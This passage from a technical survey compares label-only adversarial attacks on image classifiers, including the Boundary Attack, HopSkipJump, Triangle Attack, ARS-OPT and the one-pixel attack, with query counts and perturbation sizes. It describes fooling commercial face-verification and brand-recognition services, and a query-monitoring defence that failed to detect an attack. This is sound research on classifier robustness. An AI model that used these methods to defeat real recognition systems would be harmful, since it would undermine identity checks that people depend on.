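| 8,272 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 |
| 42,213 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.63 |
| 200,667 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 |

Between the last two rows, the number of queries rises by a factor of 4.8 and the squared change falls by a factor of 5.1. The calculation predicts that these factors should be about equal. The total drop in distance reached a hundredfold (ten-thousandfold when squared) somewhere between 8,272 and 42,213 queries.

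Most of the visible improvement therefore comes early. After about 4,500 queries, the typical change was under three brightness levels out of 255, which few people would notice. Curves for 12 other images, which cover up to two million queries, also drop steeply at first and then flatten.

The attack also makes little use of rejected proposals. *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling* (Shi, Han and Tian, 2020) describes it as a series of independent draws with constant sampling settings. The attack adjusts its step length, but a rejected proposal does not affect the directions it tries next. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) name the discarded proposals as one source of inefficiency, and their attack uses the classifier's answers for such points to estimate a gradient.

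Brunner and colleagues improved the proposals without using a gradient by replacing the Gaussian draw with smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with 15,000 queries, the share of images that came within a set distance of the original rose from 33% to 57%. Also concentrating the noise where the current image differs most from the original raised the share to 80%. Both changes reduce the effective size of the search space, as GenAttack's coarse grid does.

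### Perturbation sizes in the original tests

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet, and compared it with three white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's gradient. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which ZOO imitates, refines the perturbation over many gradient steps.

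The measure is the squared L2 size divided by the number of input values, and the table gives medians over images.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
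| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Because the figures are squared, they exaggerate the differences in length. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 28% longer than Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST, 14% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 33% shorter on ResNet-50.

The Boundary Attack uses only labels, yet it comes remarkably close to attacks with full access to the network, though the table doesn't show that it beats them. DeepFool found smaller perturbations on all three ImageNet networks. DeepFool also beat Carlini and Wagner's much more complex attack everywhere except MNIST. Brendel and colleagues left the settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack at their defaults, and tuning them might have given smaller perturbations.

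The attacks differ far more in the number of queries they use. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool used about 7 forward passes (ordinary classifications) and 37 backward passes (gradient computations). Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the price quoted earlier for Google's image service, attacking one image would cost $1,800.

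The attack uses many of those queries to shrink changes that are already too small to store in an ordinary image file, which holds only whole brightness levels. A median of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ on ResNet-50 means a typical change of 0.0003 per value, or 0.08 of a level, so saving the image would round most of the perturbation away.

For targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Brendel and colleagues used the next class in numerical order as the target. For ImageNet, they drew targets at random and used the same ones for both attacks.

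| Targeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Here the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 16%, 5% and 32% longer than the white-box attack's on the three networks. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's targeted perturbations were nearly six times as long as its untargeted ones. In the dalmatian example, the image clearly looked like a cat to a human viewer after about 10,000 queries, but the printed sequence continues to 416,094 queries.

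The walk doesn't always end at the same place. In ten untargeted runs on one image, five finished with a squared measure near 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and five near 9.9 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the second group's perturbations about one and a half times as long. A single run may therefore miss a clearly closer adversarial example. Brendel and colleagues regard the results as very stable, and the spread is small compared with the size of the starting perturbation. Li and colleagues note that the random walk is not guaranteed to converge.

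### Distance at a given number of queries

Once the Boundary Attack has a misclassified starting image, every image it accepts is also misclassified. Its success rate is therefore informative only if success requires the final image to be within a set distance of the original. The other useful measure is the distance from the original after a given number of queries.

Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v3. Each attack started from an image of the target class and counted as a success only when the L2 distance to the original image fell below 25.89, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 0.05. The plain Boundary Attack succeeded on 3% of images after 1,000 queries, 17% after 5,000 and 33% after 15,000.

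Chen and colleagues measured median L2 distances on 1,000 images from each of the smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | Untargeted | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | Targeted | 5.41 | 5.38 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
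| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

In most rows, the distance fell little between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and most of the reduction came later. At 20,000 queries, the untargeted ImageNet distance was still about 20 times 0.12, the value corresponding to the converged median in the original paper.

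These curves depend heavily on the attack's setup. Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues report reaching 10 after 4,555 on a network of the same type. The starting images, the step settings or the choice of test images could explain the gap. Brunner and colleagues observed noisy early step adjustments, which would produce a slow start like the one in the table. They also got better results from the plain attack than earlier papers had, and suggest that their starting images or settings were the reason. When another attack beats the Boundary Attack at a few thousand queries, part of its lead may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

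### Defensive distillation and two commercial classifiers

Defensive distillation hides the gradient by making the classifier's scores extreme. During training, the network divides its raw outputs by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. At test time T returns to 1, so the inputs to that conversion are T times as large. The probabilities are then so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the image barely affect them, and the gradient vanishes.

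Multiplying all the raw outputs by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the label stays the same and an attack that uses only labels is unaffected. This argument is stronger than the one for GenAttack, which avoids gradients but still depends on scores that vary.

Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and FGSM failed on both. With distillation, the Boundary Attack's median squared perturbation length rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. They call the sizes fairly similar, although the CIFAR-10 perturbations were about 50% longer. A distilled network is trained differently, so its boundary may lie a little farther from the images.

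They also expected label-only attacks to cope better with defences that add randomness, but they didn't test one. Such a defence could disrupt this attack in particular, because if a random answer leads it to accept an image that the classifier usually labels correctly, the walk continues from the wrong side of the boundary.

The last test used two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One recognises over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Brendel and colleagues chose photographs with clearly visible logos or faces, cropped and reduced them to 100 × 100 pixels, and checked that the service identified them correctly. Clarifai returns confidence scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack. The attack succeeded if the service named a different brand or person, or none.

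The paper shows five successful examples for each model. In a few, including the Shell and SAP logos, the squared measure was around 10⁻⁷, as on the ImageNet networks. For most examples it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness levels, which left slightly noticeable noise in some images. Brendel and colleagues do not report a success rate within a fixed distance or the number of queries. The test shows that the attack works on a commercial service from labels alone, but the service's models were generally harder to attack than the public networks.

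## Faster boundary methods: evolution strategies, HopSkipJump and geometric search

Unlike the Boundary Attack, many later label-only attacks use the labels from earlier queries to choose the next ones, and they find adversarial examples equally close to the original input with far fewer queries.

### An evolution strategy with one candidate

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that compare faces in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. These networks decide whether two photographs show the same person (verification) or match a photograph to someone in a gallery (identification). A dodging attack is untargeted. It starts from random noise and makes the network fail to recognise the right person. An impersonation attack is targeted. It starts from a photograph of a person the attacker has chosen and makes the network recognise that person.

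Each trial takes one query and has four steps:

- Draw random noise z on a coarse grid of 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 values, with variance σ²cᵢ for value i.
- Keep 5% of those values (about 304) and set the others to zero. The chance of keeping value i is proportional to cᵢ.
- Enlarge the noise to the full 112 × 112 pixels by bilinear interpolation.
- Add the noise to the current image x*, together with a move of μ(x − x*) towards the original x.

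The attack accepts the new image if it is still misclassified and closer to the original. The noise strength σ is always 1% of the current distance. After each batch of trials, the attack multiplies μ by exp(P − 1/5), where P is the share of recent trials that succeeded. If 40% of trials succeed, μ grows by 22%, and if none do, it shrinks by 18%.

The move towards the original is essential because noise alone would rarely bring the image closer. Dong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often it would. For a full-size face image, with the attack's initial variances and noise strength, this limit is about one trial in 35,000.

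The variances cᵢ are what the attack learns. They all start at 1, and each success updates them in two stages:

pᵢ ← 0.99 pᵢ + 0.141 zᵢ/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ²

Here p is a fading record of accepted steps, and 0.141 is √(0.01 × 1.99). Suppose 100 successful steps in a row each raise one value by σ. Its p climbs to about 8.9 and its c to about 4, so the attack becomes four times as likely to select it as a value whose c is still 1, and the noise added to it is twice as strong. If the 100 steps alternate between up and down, they cancel out in p, and c falls to about 0.9. The rule therefore favours values that keep moving in the same direction.

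This is a simplified form of covariance matrix adaptation, a standard evolution strategy. The full method also learns how pairs of values should move together, which here would take a matrix of 6,075² (about 37 million) entries. Dong and colleagues keep only the 6,075 variances.

The attack is evolutionary because it mutates a parent and keeps the better of parent and child. But it has only one parent and one child at a time, so unlike GenAttack, it isn't a population-based search. It doesn't use crossover or differences between candidates. It stores information about the search in p and c instead of in a set of candidate images.

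Dong and colleagues compared it with the Boundary Attack on 500 pairs of faces for each task. The table shows the mean squared changes they reported, converted to typical changes in brightness levels out of 255.

| Verification task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace, dodging | Boundary Attack | 39 | 25 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| SphereFace, dodging | Evolution strategy | 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
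| ArcFace, impersonation | Boundary Attack | 36 | 24 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ArcFace, impersonation | Evolution strategy | 12 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

At 5,000 queries, the evolution strategy's perturbations are about a tenth as large as the other attack's. By 100,000 queries they are nearly the same size, so the evolution strategy's advantage is mostly speed.

The learned variances explain little of it. Dong and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed, which the table compares with the complete attacks for dodging on SphereFace, all at 10,000 queries.

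| Version | Mean squared change | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 |
| Evolution strategy, fixed variances, all values | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 |
| With learned variances | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 |
| With random selection of values as well | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 |
| With selection guided by the variances | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 |
| Complete attack, with the coarse grid | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |

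Learning the variances reduced the typical change by only 4%, and using them to select values gave another 8% over selecting at random. Slow learning probably limits both gains, because if one trial in five succeeds, 10,000 queries allow only about 2,000 updates, and each moves c very little. The coarse grid more than halved the remaining change. The grid can't be too coarse, though, because with a 15 × 15 × 3 grid the attack converged quickly but to relatively large perturbations.

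The researchers also attacked a face-verification service run by the Chinese technology company Tencent, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returns a similarity score, which they converted to a yes or no with a threshold of 90. The typical change was about 13 brightness levels, compared with 33 for the Boundary Attack, but the perturbations were still several times larger than on the public networks.

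### HopSkipJump: a direction from labels

Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the points that the Boundary Attack rejects. If a trial step lands on a point that the classifier gives the original label, the misclassified region probably lies in the opposite direction. HopSkipJump collects the labels of many trial steps before it moves.

Each iteration begins with a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, which stops just on the misclassified side of the boundary. The attack then submits B points at a tiny distance δ from this boundary point, in random directions u₁ to u_B of length 1, and computes

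(1/B) Σ φ(x* + δu_b) u_b,

where φ is 1 if the point is misclassified and −1 if it is not. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.

A two-dimensional example shows why this works. The original is (0, 0), and the classifier errs wherever the second value exceeds 1, so the nearest adversarial examples lie just above (0, 1). The attack has reached the boundary at (2, 1), a distance of 2.236 from the original, and submits four points.

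| Direction u | Classifier's answer | φu |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | Wrong | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | Wrong | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.28, −0.96) | Correct | (0.28, 0.96) |
| (0.96, −0.28) | Correct | (−0.96, 0.28) |
| Average | | (−0.22, 0.66) |

Rescaled to length 1, the average is (−0.32, 0.95), about 18° from the true direction (0, 1). The first trial step is as long as the current distance, 2.236, and takes the image to (1.29, 3.12). This is farther from the original than before, at 3.38, but it is deep inside the misclassified region. A binary search along the line back to the original then meets the boundary at (0.41, 1), a distance of 1.08. One iteration has covered over nine tenths of the excess distance. (The error in the estimate happens to lean towards the original. The exact direction would have led to a distance of 1.18.)

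In iteration t, the attack first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by √t, and halves it until the image at the end of the step is misclassified. The number of random directions starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t, so later estimates are more accurate but need more queries.

The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so more than half of the random points may be misclassified. In that case the surplus of positive answers adds noise to the average. HopSkipJump therefore subtracts the mean answer φ̄ before averaging:

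1/(B − 1) Σ (φ(x* + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

In the example φ̄ is zero, so the direction stays the same.

The method depends on being very close to the boundary. For L2 attacks, Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by the number of input values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the binary search takes about 26 queries, and a distance of 10 gives a δ of 0.00007 for the whole image. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round such changes away, so an attacker would need a much larger δ and get a rougher estimate.

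With 100 or more directions per iteration, 1,000 queries allow only about five iterations. Even so, these iterations bring the image much closer to the original than 1,000 queries of a random walk do. The table gives median L2 distances on the same networks as the earlier Boundary Attack table.

| Attack | Boundary Attack, 5,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 1,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
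|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 5.45 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, targeted | 5.38 | 1.98 | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5.91 | 0.59 | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 31.95 | 2.71 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 82.91 | 40.92 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, HopSkipJump's adversarial images are closer to the originals after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack's are after 20,000. On MNIST, the two attacks end at almost the same distance. The Boundary Attack's slow start in these tests exaggerates the early gap. However, Debenedetti and colleagues report a faster Boundary Attack run, and HopSkipJump still got closer on ImageNet with its first 1,000 queries than that run did with over 4,000.

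HopSkipJump has an L∞ version that uses only the signs of the estimated direction and returns to the boundary by clipping values instead of scaling the whole perturbation. In untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries, about 70% of its adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 changed no value by more than 8 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that success rate, but it minimises L2, so a comparison in L∞ puts it at a disadvantage. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries were enough for HopSkipJump to keep every change within 16 levels for half the images.

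Targeted attacks remain much harder. HopSkipJump starts them from an arbitrary image of the target class, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this can trap the search in a poor part of the boundary. Targeted HopSkipJump matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but did not match it on ImageNet within the budget of 25,000.

### Triangle Attack: leaving the boundary

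HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate a direction. Some later attacks do without the estimate and rely on geometry instead. In *Triangle Attack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) begin with the fact that the original, the current adversarial image and the next one always form a triangle. Let β be the angle at the original, α the angle at the next image and d the current distance. By the law of sines, the new distance is

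d × sin(α + β) / sin α.

The new image is closer whenever β + 2α exceeds 180°. With α at 90° and β at 30°, the distance falls by 13%. Raising α to 95.7°, the largest value the attack allows, increases the reduction to 18% but also makes the new image more likely to be classified correctly.

When α is 90°, all the possible new images lie on a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains why several attacks search there. If the boundary is flat, the lines from its nearest point to the original and to the current image meet at a right angle, so that point lies on the semicircle. SurFree searches such semicircles in random planes, while CGBA first estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and uses it to choose the plane.

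Triangle Attack also chooses its planes at random. Each contains the original, the current image and a random direction among the image's lowest frequencies, which describe its broad patterns of light and dark. The attack tries a small β, normally 11.25°, on one side of the line to the original and then on the other. With α at 90°, a success removes at least 1.9% of the distance to the original. If both trials fail, the attack drops the plane after two queries. Otherwise it runs a short binary search for a larger β. Each success raises α by 0.01 radians and each failure lowers it by 0.0005 radians, so 20 failures undo one success.

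Wang and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries on 200 ImageNet images. The limits of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 below are root-mean-square changes on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 26, 13 and 2.6 brightness levels.

| Network | HopSkipJump: 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Triangle Attack: 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.5% | 58.5% | 13.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% | 100% | 94.0% | 51.5% |
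| ResNet-101 | 71.5% | 37.5% | 12.0% | 99.0% | 88.5% | 40.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.5% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 96.5% | 81.5% | 30.0% |

This lead depends on the search space as well as the triangles. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack directly on pixel values, its success rate on ResNet-18 at the 0.05 limit fell from 94.0% to 17.5%, below HopSkipJump's 51.0%. Searching all frequencies gave 85.0%. The geometry takes little computation, but it needs a search space in which random directions are often useful.

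The attack is also weaker when an attacker wants very small perturbations and can make many queries. With perturbations limited to 0.01, it succeeded no more than 60% of the time on ResNet-18, even with 10,000 queries. A combined version that switched to gradient estimation after 2,000 queries reached 95% with 7,000 queries, while the best of the earlier attacks reached 92% with 9,000.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack has to return to the boundary. After each successful triangle, they added a binary search that moved the new image back to the boundary, and they varied the length of the search. At a budget of 1,000 queries, success was highest without the search and fell steadily as the search got longer, with the largest drop at the 0.01 limit. The search left fewer queries for new triangles, and the distance it saved did not make up for that loss.

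The result applies to attacks that can make progress from anywhere inside the misclassified region. Triangle Attack needs only a misclassified image that can move closer to the original. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction from random nearby points, which must include both labels. Deep inside the region, every nearby point would be misclassified, so HopSkipJump has to return to the boundary first. Returning is therefore necessary for estimating the boundary's direction, but not for every boundary method. Triangle Attack still uses the boundary, since its binary search for β finds the largest angle that keeps the image misclassified.

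### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (May 2025) named CGBA and CGBA-H, its variant for targeted attacks, as the state of the art. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still used both as baselines. Papers on newer attacks report better results, but the attacks minimise different norms and some also use substitute networks, so the results do not form a single ranking.

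*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, an L∞ attack that builds on RayS. RayS considers only directions that move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every value going up and finds the distance to the boundary by binary search. It then reverses the sign for half the image, keeps the reversal if the boundary is now nearer, and repeats with smaller and smaller blocks. ADBA, a successor to RayS, avoids most of the binary searches by comparing two reversals at the same distance.

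DPAttack draws its starting direction from the frequencies in the original image, which takes no queries, and divides the image into blocks that keep coherent patterns together instead of into equal parts. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, especially at low budgets. They also report that Blacklight, a defence that monitors the stream of queries, detected none of their attacks.

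Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison for L2 in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, testing their attack, ARS-OPT, against 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet images. ARS-OPT searches over directions from the original image instead of over images. For each direction θ, f(θ) is the distance at which the label first changes. A binary search can measure f, which varies smoothly enough to have a slope even though the label does not. Li and colleagues describe this change of variable as the basis of an earlier attack, OPT, and its faster successor, Sign-OPT.

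Sign-OPT saves queries mainly by using a single query to test whether a small change of direction brings the boundary nearer. It submits the point at the old distance f(θ) along the new direction. If that point is misclassified, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. In the two-dimensional example, f is 2.236 in the direction of (2, 1). At the same distance in the slightly steeper direction of (2, 1.2), the point's second value is 1.15, so the classifier misclassifies it and the boundary is nearer in the steeper direction. Sign-OPT repeats this test for q random directions, then adds them up, with a minus sign for those that bring the boundary nearer and a plus sign for the rest, to get an estimate v of the direction in which f rises fastest.

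ARS-OPT adds momentum. It keeps a second direction m, which accumulates earlier moves, and estimates the slope at a point between the two:

θ̃ = (1 − a)θ + am

θ ← θ̃ − g₁/L

m ← m − (ζ/a)g₂

Here a sets how far to look ahead, and L and ζ control the step sizes. Both g₁ and g₂ point along v. The first is the part of the slope that v captures, which the attack measures by comparing f at θ̃ with f a short distance along v. The second is the same quantity multiplied by

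D / ((2/π)(q − 1) + 1),

where D is the number of values searched. The multiplier is needed because v captures only a small share of the slope. If q is 100 and D is 150,528, v is typically 88.8° from the true direction, almost a right angle, though its alignment is still about eight times that of a single random direction. Scaling up makes g₂ correct on average. Individual estimates remain noisy, but the noise partly cancels as m accumulates them.

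Xu and colleagues prove that if f is smooth and convex, the error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. A neural network's boundary may not meet these conditions, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

ARS-OPT-S is a version of ARS-OPT that draws its random directions on a coarse grid of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 values. PARS-OPT adds directions computed from substitute networks, which makes it similar to a transfer attack. The table gives mean L2 distances on Inception-v4, which is a convolutional network, and on Swin, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. In the table, QEBA is HopSkipJump with its random directions drawn from a smaller space, and "evolution strategy" is the attack by Dong and colleagues.

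| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Targeted: 20,000 | Swin, untargeted: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Targeted: 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Evolution strategy | 42.66 | 10.84 | 15.61 | 49.24 | 15.74 | 16.56 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
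| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 | 29.24 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 12.73 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Among the attacks in the table that use no substitute, ARS-OPT-S is clearly the best on Swin and in targeted attacks at 20,000 queries. Its mean distance of 3.79 for targeted attacks on Swin corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels. But in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, QEBA and CGBA-H get much closer to the original image than ARS-OPT-S does at 2,000 queries, and QEBA is still slightly ahead at 10,000.

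The gain from momentum depends on the task. ARS-OPT and Sign-OPT both search at full resolution and estimate directions from signs in the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of momentum. In targeted attacks on Swin, momentum reduces the distance from 19.95 to 6.96, but in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries it slightly increases it. The coarse grid helps in every column, and in untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries it reduces the distance more than momentum does on both networks.

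Xu and colleagues list the evolution strategy as running without dimension reduction, although the coarse grid was its most valuable part in Dong and colleagues' own tests. The complete attack might therefore do considerably better than the results in its row. The comparison does not include Triangle Attack.

Xu and colleagues also made untargeted attacks on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, which uses a large vision transformer and is trained to match images with text. They counted an attack as successful if its L2 distance was below √(0.001 × D). For a 224 × 224 colour image, this limit is about 12.3, or a typical change of 8 brightness levels.

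| Attack | Mean L2: 2,000 queries | Mean L2: 10,000 | Success: 2,000 queries | Success: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 49.44 | 35.71 | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | 47.42 | 24.02 | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 18.67 | 8.38 | 48.7% | 78.8% |

Without substitute networks, ARS-OPT failed on more than two thirds of the images even with 10,000 queries, although it improved more than Sign-OPT as the budget grew. Adding two substitutes, a ResNet-50 and the transformer-based ConViT, raised success to 78.8%. Xu and colleagues did not report results for the coarse-grid version on CLIP, so that version might close part of the gap without substitutes.

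## Changing only a few pixels: the one-pixel attack and SparseEvo

Boundary methods that minimise L2 usually alter nearly every pixel by a small amount. A sparse attack instead minimises L0, the number of pixels changed, and lets each changed pixel take any colour.

The attacker must decide which pixels to change and what colours to give them. The first decision is discrete. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which gives about 9 trillion different sets of five. L0 has no useful gradient, because a pixel counts once whether its value changes by 0.001 or by 1. The classifier's gradient is also a poor guide, since it describes the effect of small changes and a sparse attack may move a pixel from one end of the brightness range to the other. Finding the smallest set of pixels is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. Population-based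 search only has to compare complete candidates, which can include both pixel positions and colours.

Gradients still help an attacker who has them. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran σ-zero, a white-box attack that smooths the sparsity constraint so that it can use gradients. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, σ-zero fooled the network on every ImageNet image while changing a median of 0.01% of the input.

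According to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), most black-box L0 attacks either start with a few changed pixels and add more, or start with a successful alteration and restore some of the changed pixels. The one-pixel attack changes very few pixels and uses the classifier's scores, while SparseEvo starts with a successful alteration, restores pixels and uses only the classifier's labels.

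### One pixel as five numbers

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes each changed pixel with five numbers: its two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel attack needs 15 numbers and a five-pixel attack needs 25.

The search algorithm is differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. The usual formula is

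child = a + F(b − c),

where a, b and c are different candidates drawn at random and F is a scale factor, here 0.5. The example below uses invented candidates for a CIFAR-10 image.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| b | 18 | 9 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| c | 10 | 15 | 130 | 60 | 110 |
| b − c | 8 | −6 | 120 | 60 | −80 |
| 0.5 × (b − c) | 4 | −3 | 60 | 30 | −40 |
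| Child | 16 | 17 | 260 | 70 | 50 |

After its red value is clipped to 255, the child changes the pixel in column 16, row 17 to orange-red. It then competes only with its parent, the existing candidate with the same index in the population. If the classifier gives the target class a score of 0.03 with the parent's change and 0.08 with the child's, the child replaces the parent. Because each child can replace only its own parent, copies of one good candidate can't quickly fill the population.

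The steps shrink as the candidates converge, as in artificial bee colony search. The subtraction treats a pixel's position as a quantity, like its brightness. This helps only if changes to nearby pixels have similar effects.

Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between b and c, which is probably a misprint. In the example, the plus sign would put the child at column 26, row 32, with a red value of 390. Permitted coordinates and colour values are never negative, so adding them would keep pushing candidates towards the bottom right corner and towards white. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula with a minus sign.

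The one-pixel attack uses a population of 400 and produces 400 children per generation, for up to 100 generations. The initial positions are spread evenly over the image, and the initial colours come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. Nearly a third of those colour values fall outside the 0-to-255 range, and clipping would turn them into the darkest or brightest values. The attack doesn't use crossover. On CIFAR-10, the fitness is the target class's score, and the search stops early once that score passes 50%. On ImageNet, the attack is untargeted and lowers the true class's score, stopping early once that score drops below 5%.

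### Success on small and large images

The best-known results come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set published by the competition site Kaggle, which includes rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded images. Su and colleagues attacked 500 images on each of three networks, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine targeted attacks worked.

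| Network and images | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 68.7% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 23.2% | 72.9% | 12,400 |
| VGG-16, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 17.1% | 63.5% | 20,000 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | not tested | 16.0% | 25,600 |

At 400 queries per generation, the mean query counts correspond to 31 to 64 generations. These means appear to exclude failed attacks, because they measure the queries needed to produce an adversarial image. An image that resisted all nine targeted attacks would use about 360,000 queries.

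Untargeted success was much lower on correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, at 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% on the three networks. Targeted success was between 3.6% and 6.0%. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on clean images. However, to save time they also reduced the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations, and they slightly altered two of the networks, so image quality may not explain the whole difference.

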